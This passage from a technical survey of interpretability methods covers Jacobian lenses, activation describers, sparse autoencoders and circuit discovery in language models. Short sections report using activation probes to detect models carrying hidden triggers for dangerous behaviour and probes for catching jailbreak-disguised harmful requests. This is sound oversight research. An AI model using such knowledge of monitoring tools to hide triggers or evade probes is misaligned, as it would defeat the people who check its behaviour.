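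lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here "norm" is the model's usual normalisation step. If J were the identity matrix, this lens would be the same as the logit lens. A Jacobian from one prompt would mix the words an activation generally promotes with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging is meant to isolate the general tendency. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can show words the model is disposed to output at some point, even if it won't output them next.

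Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. When the model was partway through writing "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers it showed the rest of "crookedly". According to Barez and colleagues, the lens is useful from about 38% to 92% of this model's depth. It shows mostly noise before that range and mostly the next token after it.

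Editing activations along the directions that the lens finds can also change what the model reports. After the model had chosen a sport without naming it, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "Soccer" part of its activations with an equal amount of "Rugby", and the output was "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

But the lens describes only a small part of an activation. Combinations of up to about 25 lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. The lens can also miss properties that the model is using. Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. The word appeared only when the researchers asked about the tense. Grammatical number could well behave the same way, in which case a probe would find it at "cabinet" but the lens would miss it.

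There are technical limits too. A concept that takes several tokens may show up only as a fragment, so "photo" might stand for "photoperiodism" or "photograph". *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that each Jacobian is accurate only near the activation where it is computed, and that averaging many of them can badly distort some of their structure.

### Describing an activation in sentences

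A language model can also translate an activation into ordinary text. Patchscopes, the simplest way to do this, needs no training. The researcher writes a prompt with an obvious pattern, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and replaces the activation at the question mark with the one under study. If the model continues with "London", the activation presumably contains information about London. But the model was not trained on activations inserted this way, so its output can be distorted.

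LatentQA fine-tunes a second model, the describer, on activations paired with questions and answers. To create an example, researchers might tell the target model to sound triumphant in its next reply and store an activation from that instruction. They then train the describer to answer a question about the reply's tone from the activation alone.

Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained the describer on a wider range of tasks. The describer receives a question and a row of placeholder tokens, where the researchers insert the activations. It learns from yes/no questions about texts, questions about system prompts (the standing instructions given to a chatbot), and the task of predicting the words before or after an activation. The prediction task requires no hand-made labels, so training can use very large amounts of text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural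 Language Autoencoders* (2026) used this method to train an oracle for a model with about 7 billion parameters. The oracle answered singular/plural questions, a task left out of its training, with 84.1% accuracy, against 50% for guessing.

Natural language autoencoders do away with the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model together. One turns an activation h into a description z, and the other, R, tries to rebuild h from the description alone. The loss is the average squared error,

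L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

and the researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Untrained copies produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tuned both on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 by rewarding descriptions that led to better reconstructions, though the loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true.

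The descriptions have some connection to what the model does next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of the activation at the end of a rhyming couplet's first line and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words. They rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd.

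### Tests for guessing from the prompt

An activation usually carries much of the prompt. Because a describer is itself a language model, it may recover the prompt from the activation and work out an answer from that. For example, if the prompt is "The keys" and the describer can recover the word "keys", it can answer "plural" without any insight into the target model.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether describers read anything beyond the prompt, using questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and describer, LatentQA averaged 0.64 and Patchscopes 0.38. The same model scored 0.64 when it saw only the prompt and the question. With Ministral 8B, using only this text worked best, scoring 0.68 against 0.61 for LatentQA and 0.27 for Patchscopes.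 These evaluations therefore can't show that a describer reads anything beyond the prompt.

They then trained a separate model to rebuild the prompt from a layer's activations, and asked an ordinary copy of Llama to answer from the rebuilt text. This method scored 0.82 on currencies, against 0.79 for LatentQA, and was close to LatentQA on most other kinds of fact. LatentQA could therefore be recovering the prompt and guessing from it, though this result doesn't prove that it does.

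Li and colleagues' most telling experiment used invented people whose details were not in the prompts. When they trained only the target model on the people's biographies, LatentQA and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six attributes, such as favourite food. When they trained only the describer on the biographies, LatentQA scored between 0.12 and 0.45, although the target model had never learned the facts. The zeros are harder to interpret, because a linear probe in a related test recovered the attributes with only 0.18 to 0.38 accuracy, so the activations may not have held them in an easily readable form. That can't explain how LatentQA answered questions about facts the target never learned.

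In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) tested whether an activation oracle could detect a difference in the model's state when the words were the same. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, with a necessary fact missing from one problem in each pair, and found 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in the model's reasoning about either version. The oracle received the activations on these fragments and had to judge whether information was missing. It gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. This is evidence against the oracle only if the activations on those words encode whether the fact is missing, which a probe could check.

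The same researchers found a case where the oracle did read something beyond the text. When they steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change, while a language model reading the output did not. But on politically censored topics, the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the paper version of this work, recommends two standard checks: running the describer without activations, and testing it on tasks it can't solve by recovering nearby text.

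Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to improve oracles by changing the training data, the number of layers and the way activations are inserted, but they call the gains in capability marginal. An oracle's failure to name a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes fine-tuned oracles that failed to name a particular concept even though a linear probe could still find it inside the oracle itself. For free-text answers, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that agreement across 20 sampled answers gave the best-calibrated measure of confidence. But answers can also agree because they share a bias. When Jakkli and colleagues asked their oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept returning 10 and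 12 regardless of the problem.

An autoencoder's description can contain enough information to rebuild the activation and still be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* started one autoencoder on ordinary summaries and another on deliberately false ones. After training, they explained 70% and 68% of the variance, respectively, but a Claude model judged 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims about the text to be implausible. The first autoencoder's share of plausible claims also fell during reinforcement learning, from 21% to 7.6%.

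That experiment used a small model and relatively little data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. About 64% of its claims about themes held up, but only 24% of its claims about details did. They advise trusting themes more than details, and claims that recur at several positions more than those that appear once. They also concede that a language model reading the full prompt would probably do well on their main evaluations.

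*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that reconstruction is a poor test of truth because a sentence only has to pick out the right activation, which it can do while misdescribing what the activation does. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims by changing the method, but found that extended training can worsen performance on some tests of hidden knowledge.

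### Matching the method to the question

A linear probe is the natural choice for a known concept with labelled examples, especially if the goal is only to detect it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study of models with a hidden trigger for dangerous behaviour. The researchers took "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average activation for "no" from the average for "yes". They then scored each new prompt by the dot product of its activation with this difference. A prompt with the trigger scored higher than one without it more than 99% of the time, even though the examples used to compute the difference contained neither the trigger nor the dangerous behaviour.

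A lens is the better fit when there is no specific concept to label and the question is which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. The logit lens needs almost no computation and is usually adequate in late layers. The Jacobian lens is worth the extra computation in the middle layers, particularly when the model may be working through steps that it doesn't write down.

Describers are useful when the researcher doesn't yet know what to look for. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder repeatedly mentioned that other language well before the reply began, which led them to suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

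## How can one find features without naming them in advance?

A probe needs labels, and a describer interprets the activations from one prompt at a time. To list what a layer represents without naming it beforehand, a researcher needs a way to split any activation into meaningful parts.

Neurons are the obvious parts to try. They are somewhat natural units, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. But many neurons have mixed meanings, as superposition would predict. The entries of the residual stream are even less natural as units. As Barez and colleagues explain, the stream's axes aren't special. Rotating them all and adjusting the matrices that read from and write to the stream would leave the computation essentially the same.

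Researchers therefore look for directions instead. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which supplied the features in Marks and colleagues' agreement circuit. SAEs are a form of dictionary learning, which neuroscientists applied to natural images in the 1990s.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

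z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code z is from 4 to more than 30 times as long as the activation x in the studies below, but nearly all its entries should be zero on any one token. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of z is the strength of that direction in x. Researchers call these entries features, or latents when they want to avoid implying that the model itself uses them.

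Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over millions of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the entries of z, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. Counting the nonzero entries would be a more direct measure of sparsity, but the count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent couldn't reduce it.

In a small example with invented numbers, the activation is x = (3, 4), λ is 1, and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder's rows are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with biases of 0, 0 and −0.5. The encoder computes −1, −2 and 4.5, which ReLU turns into the code z = (0, 0, 4.5). The decoder then returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). The table compares z with two codes that reconstruct x exactly.

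| Code z | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 4.5) | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The penalty favours one feature over two, as intended, but it also favours 4.5 over the correct value of 5, a side effect called shrinkage. Training normally keeps every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could reduce the penalty by doubling the directions' lengths and halving the code's values, without making the code any sparser.

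Researchers usually judge an SAE by the share of variance that x̂ explains and by how much worse the model predicts text when x̂ replaces x. Neither measure shows that the SAE found the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

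### Variants

Several designs avoid shrinkage. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues use one path to decide which features are on and another to set their strengths.

TopK SAEs drop the penalty, keep the k largest encoder values on each token and set the rest to zero. In the example above, with k = 1 and no bias, the third feature would keep its full value of 5. Without the penalty, there is no λ to tune, and k directly sets the number of active features, commonly between 32 and 150. But a comma gets as many features as a difficult technical term. BatchTopK fixes this by applying the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others.

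JumpReLU SAEs address a different weakness of ReLU, which lets through every positive value, however small. Each feature learns a threshold τ:

z = a if a > τ, and 0 otherwise

where a is the encoder's value. Weak values disappear and strong ones pass through unchanged. The jump gives no useful gradient, so training relies on an approximation. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU gives the best reconstruction at a given sparsity but needs the most tuning, and that such gains don't reliably improve performance on practical tasks. The benchmarks for those tasks have problems too. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited a standard suite and found that several of its metrics were noisy or failed to track how many true features an SAE had recovered.

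### Labels and their scores

Training produces thousands of features that have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers collect passages on which the feature is active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. The simplest approach uses only the passages that activate the feature most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) instead gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because a feature's weaker activations can look quite different from its strongest ones. One of the labels described adverbs of frequency, such as "often".

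A language model then uses the label to predict the feature's behaviour on other passages. It judges which passages activate the feature in a detection test, and whether a highlighted token does in a fuzzing test. Paulo and Belrose used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so guessing would score 0.5. Labels in a dictionary of about 32,000 features averaged 0.72, and only a quarter scored above 0.8.

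A feature may score low because its label is poor. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, scored the same features in Pythia-1.4B twice. The score was 0.551 when a Qwen model wrote the labels and a Mistral model tested them, and 0.669 when the models swapped roles. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* addresses this problem with scoring methods that need no written label.

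High average scores can also mislead because they count rare and common features equally, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in a 2025 research update. They imagined a dictionary in which most features each detect one word pair, while a few uninterpretable features reconstruct everything else. Its average score would be excellent, even though the features active on a typical token would be uninterpretable. They recommend weighting each score by how often the feature is active.

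A more basic problem is that even an untrained model's features can get good labels. Heap and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that the scores can be just as high for a network with random weights. This is possible because even a random network receives real words, and some directions in it will respond to particular ones. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones, which scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAEs. A good label therefore shows that a feature's activity follows a pattern someone can describe, but not that the model learned the pattern in training or how the feature affects the output.

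### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE trained on an MLP's output can show which features the output contains, but not how the MLP computed them. A transcoder reads the MLP's input and learns to imitate its output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x_in + b_enc)

loss = ‖x_out − (W_dec z + b_dec)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The result is a sparse substitute for the MLP. A feature's encoder row is the direction that activates it, and its decoder column is the direction it adds to the residual stream. The dot product of an earlier feature's decoder column with a later feature's encoder row therefore gives the strength of their direct connection, ignoring attention and normalisation.

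In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so the same feature doesn't have to reappear at each layer. Cross-layer transcoders are the basis for attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a prompt. They take a lot of compute to train, because a model with L layers needs L encoders and L(L + 1)/2 decoders, or 18 encoders and 171 decoders for 18 layers. Barez and colleagues cite a training time of about 3,844 hours on an H100 GPU for Gemma-2-9B. They also report that when researchers replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with transcoder outputs, its top prediction matched the original's on only about half the prompts. Researchers can make the match exact on a single prompt by freezing the attention weights and adding correction terms, but the transcoder then doesn't explain the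 attention or the corrections.

Crosscoders compare activations from several places. They combine the activations of several layers into one code and use a separate decoder to reconstruct each layer:

z = ReLU(W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + b)

x̂₁ = D₁z + b₁, x̂₂ = D₂z + b₂, and so on

A feature that persists through ten layers can then be one entry instead of ten. The inputs can also come from two models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. If a feature's decoder vector is long for one model and almost zero for the other, the feature may represent something that only the first model has.

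### Splitting and absorption

In a poorly tuned SAE, 10–50% of the features may be dead, meaning they almost never activate. Dead features waste space but are easy to spot. Features that are too broad or too narrow can be harder to notice.

Features can split as the dictionary grows. A feature for "bank" may split usefully into one for investment banks and another for river banks, or it may split into several that merely detect the word in different contexts. This makes it hard to say how many features a model has, because the answer depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

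In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for everything else about the word. With a separate feature for each direction, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single "short" feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on "short" but still activates on other words that start with S. Its strongest examples would all start with S, so they wouldn't reveal the gap. To find it, a researcher can train a probe for the same property and look for words where the probe responds but the feature does not.

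### Dictionaries that change with the seed

If SAEs recovered a model's own units, two training runs that differed only in their random starting weights should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this by finding the best one-to-one pairing between the features of two SAEs. They counted a feature as shared only if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder weights matched it with the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time (1 means identical directions).

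In a dictionary of about 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. For a smaller dictionary on Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%, and even across nine runs, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Overlap fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. Some of the unshared features had good labels. The label for one, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865, although the feature it was matched with in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that make sense to a person.

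In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in nearly all the runs or almost none. The overlap was higher than for Llama, probably because the model and layer were different, the dictionary was smaller, and the test was looser, comparing only decoder directions. The unstable features mattered less on average. Removing many of them barely affected reconstruction, while removing a quarter as many stable ones worsened it far more. Labels referred to substrings for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones.

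The unstable features together filled much the same region of activation space from run to run, which suggests they were not just noise, although each run divided that region along different directions. A claim about such a region may therefore hold across seeds even when a claim about a single feature does not. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often across several runs. After brief tuning, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard SAE.

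### Massive activations

Some transformer activations are enormous in a few dimensions, often at the first token. Attention heads put their weight on these positions when no other position is useful to attend to. Delisle and Tan found that these activations cause 70–99.9% of all variance in the middle layers of ten models to lie along a single direction. This concentration distorts both the usual measure of an SAE's quality and the usual ranking of its features.

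If one direction holds 99% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, missing a third of the remaining variance lowers explained variance by only a third of a percentage point. For Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

The effect on rankings arises because TopK allows more than one way to reconstruct the same signal. Suppose the dominant signal is (10, 0). One feature pointing along (1, 0) can reconstruct it with an activation of 10. So can two features pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 6.25, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK treats these solutions equally as long as both fit within k, so different runs produce different sets of tilted features. Removing one tilted feature leaves the other's sideways part of 3.75 uncancelled, which can disrupt the model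 badly. The removed feature then looks very important, even though its presence depends on the random seed.

In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. An L1 penalty discourages the tilted solution because that solution's activations add up to 12.5 instead of 10. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred across runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

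Another fix is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised recurrence among the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, leaving the tilted features out of the ranking works about as well. But neither fix makes the whole dictionary stable. With the dominant direction removed, only 44–68% of all features recurred, so massive activations explain the instability at the top of the ranking much better than they explain seed dependence in general. Gemma-2's top features were stable without either fix, and normalising activations first avoids most of the distortion in several published sets of SAEs.

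### Harmful intent: SAE features against plain probes

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs found the concepts a model uses, they should help with some practical task. They chose detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The final test used different datasets, unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful. They expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to cope better with this change than an ordinary linear probe, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

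The ordinary probe did better on the new data, with an AUROC (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one) above 0.999. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features fitted the training data well but was clearly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Some of the information was already missing from the SAE reconstructions. Training a linear probe on x̂ instead of x lowered AUROC by 0.048 on the new data but by only 0.0018 on familiar data.

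Smith and colleagues concede that this result has several possible explanations. For example, harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have failed. But other groups had found similar weaknesses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 classification tasks and found no overall advantage for SAEs, even when data was scarce or labels were noisy. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers say that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

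The DeepMind team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority and turned to other work, including comparing models and studying reasoning models. It kept SAEs as a tool but suggested that the field had over-invested in them. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the update, said in a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he had learned little from the team's SAE work in the first half of 2024.

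### The case for exploration

The main reply is that these comparisons tested SAEs on the wrong task. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out that the negative results come from tasks where the researcher had already named the concept. A probe should do better on those tasks because it uses the original activation, while an SAE can only lose information. SAEs are more promising when the researcher wants to find out which concepts matter. For instance, given thousands of news headlines and their click rates, a researcher can train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, select the features that predict clicks, and label them. This method produced more hypotheses that passed a statistical test than topic models or prompting a language model did. Faulty features matter less here because, once a feature has suggested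 a concept, people can label the headlines for that concept directly and discard the feature.

In DeepMind's own project, the team discovered that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so the team cleaned its data, which also improved the ordinary probe it was using for comparison.

However, the division between known and unknown concepts is less clear than Peng and colleagues suggest. Finding an accidental pattern in a dataset is exploration, and Kantamneni and colleagues matched SAEs at it with simpler methods, such as looking for the texts on which a linear probe responds most strongly. The headline study shows that SAEs help people explore text, but they could do so even if their features weren't the units a language model computes with. Peng and colleagues' better evidence about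 models comes from work on rhyming, where a sparse dictionary revealed a "rabbit" feature that was active before the model began the line ending in that word. The researchers didn't have to suspect the feature beforehand, and they then confirmed its role by intervening.

### What a found feature licenses

A discovered feature is a candidate for a unit that the model uses. If an SAE contains a feature labelled "plural nouns" and the label predicts the feature's activity on new examples well, a researcher can claim that the feature tends to be active on plural nouns. Claiming that the model uses it to choose between "is" and "are" requires further tests. Barez and colleagues recommend checking the feature's necessity and sufficiency, and its specificity, meaning whether its effects are limited to the concept in its label.

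Delisle and Tan ran a test of this kind on subject–verb agreement. They chose five features from the 50 most important and patched them to try to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". A patch succeeded if it changed the verb when the subject's number changed, but not when only another noun's number changed. With the original rankings, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded the tilted features, it rose to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, which didn't have the ranking problem, it was about 64% either way.

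## How do discovery methods trace a circuit?

A list of features or heads doesn't show how they work together. Two heads that both affect the choice between "is" and "are" might act in sequence, with the second using the first's output, or independently. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to trace the connections between the parts.

### The model as a graph

Circuit searches treat the model as a graph. The nodes are usually the attention heads, the MLPs, the input embeddings and the output logits. Because layers only add to the residual stream, a node's input is the sum of all earlier nodes' outputs, so every node has an edge to every later node.

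By this count, GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 158 nodes. It has 32,491 edges because researchers treat the query, key and value inputs of each head as separate destinations. They separate these inputs because an earlier head can change where a later head attends without changing what that head copies from there.

Patching a node changes what every later node receives from it, while patching an edge changes what only one of them receives. If we patch the edge from head A to head B, B receives A's counterfactual output and all the other nodes still receive the original one. To test a whole circuit, researchers patch every edge outside it at once. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input to a node v as

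input(v) = Σ [k · z_u + (1 − k) · z̃_u], summed over all earlier nodes u

Here k is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't, z_u is u's output in the current run, and z̃_u is its output on the counterfactual prompt. Keeping every edge gives the ordinary run, and keeping none gives the counterfactual run.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the best-known circuit in a language model by searching by hand. *Interpretability in the Wild* studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the behaviour as the logit of the correct name (here, Mary) minus the logit of the repeated name (John). This difference averaged 3.56 and was positive 99.3% of the time. For counterfactuals, they filled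 the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and none was the right answer.

They worked backwards from the logits using path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen paths. They first patched each head's direct path to the logits and found a few late heads with large effects. They then looked for the earlier heads that changed the queries of those late heads, and repeated the step from there. The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. ("S" in the table stands for the subject, John.)

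| Group | Role |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first, which provides the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | At the last word, read this information and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
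| Name mover heads (3) | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads (2) | Copy the name with the opposite sign, which lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover heads (8) | Copy the name when the main name movers are ablated |

Together, these heads find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues supported each role with separate experiments. To check that name movers copy names, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

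They also found that the early heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Patching in the early heads' outputs from sentences with altered position information lowered the metric at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the metric fell by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly began to copy the name. Anyone who had judged the name movers by ablation alone would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

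The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of these later MLPs together left the model unable to do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To check a circuit, researchers keep its parts as they are, replace everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. With M for the full model, C for the circuit and ∅ for an empty circuit, the recovered share is

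faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's average F, and 0 means it does no better than replacing everything. This score is narrower than faithfulness in the general sense because it compares only outputs. A circuit could match the model's output but compute it differently.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler version without the baseline F(∅). They replaced each activation outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences. F fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the behaviour.

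But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, scored about as well. To distinguish such circuits, Wang and colleagues proposed two more criteria. The first is completeness, meaning that the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. If it does, removing any set of parts K should affect the circuit and the full model equally:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K

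Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and needs only one of them to produce the answer. A circuit with just one mechanism is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the model can still produce the answer and the circuit can't.

The second criterion, minimality, requires every part to matter. For each part v, there should be some set K whose removal makes v important:

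|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| should be large for some K

K allows for redundancy. In the same example, removing one mechanism changes nothing until the other is gone.

Each part of the circuit passed the minimality test with an effect of at least 1% of the original F, which is a low threshold. The circuit also seemed complete when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the worst possible K, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original F. The model must therefore use something for this task that the circuit lacks.

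The most convincing evidence for the circuit is a successful prediction. If the model rules out names that occur twice, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should make it choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a third "John" instead of a second "Mary" lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

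The metric also limits what the circuit can explain. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on this task is only 79.7%. This is lower than 99.3% probably because the paper counts an answer as correct only if the right name scores higher than every other word, not just the other name. A circuit chosen by comparing two names can't explain why the model sometimes gives a third word the highest score.

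### How the ablation changes the score

The 87% also depends heavily on the measurement procedure. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable procedures, some of which produced scores above 100% or below 0%.

Replacing edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. The median was well over 100% when the edge replacements also distinguished token positions, although this version best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Using activations from single counterfactual sentences instead of averages lowered the scores, and so did replacing activations at every position. Scores were higher when the averages came from a larger set of sentences, and when the names appeared in one order rather than the other.

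The circuit's score also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose F is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another for the full model, and 3 and 1 on the same prompts for the circuit. Averaging F first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores on the real data by dividing first.

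A circuit can also average close to 100% while overshooting on some prompts and failing on others. Results for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different tasks. Zero ablation sets activations to zero, which deletes everything they carry, including the information that the next word should be a name. Mean ablation replaces them with averages from similar sentences, which keeps that information and removes only what distinguishes one sentence from another. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if it should include only the selection of which name.

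They demonstrated the point on a tiny transformer built from a known program, which outputs the proportion of x's so far in a sequence. One of its edges carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input, so patching the edge has no effect and makes it seem unnecessary. Setting the edge to zero, however, removes the positions and breaks the program. Whether the edge belongs in the "true" circuit therefore depends on whether working with positions counts as part of the task.

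Extreme scores also occur on tasks other than identifying indirect objects. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. Barez and colleagues point to a 2026 metric by Wu and Barez that keeps scores between 0 and 1. Bounding the scores makes averages less sensitive to outliers, but researchers still have to choose an ablation.

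### Removing edges one at a time

Searching by hand is slow, and GPT-2 small is a very small model by current standards. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It needs a set of original prompts, matching counterfactuals and a threshold τ:

1. Start with the full graph, and store every activation from the counterfactual prompts.
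2. Go to the output node and take one of its incoming edges.
3. Patch that edge, run the model, and measure how far its predictions move from those of the full model.
4. If the distance grows by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, keep it.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move back through the earlier nodes in the same way.

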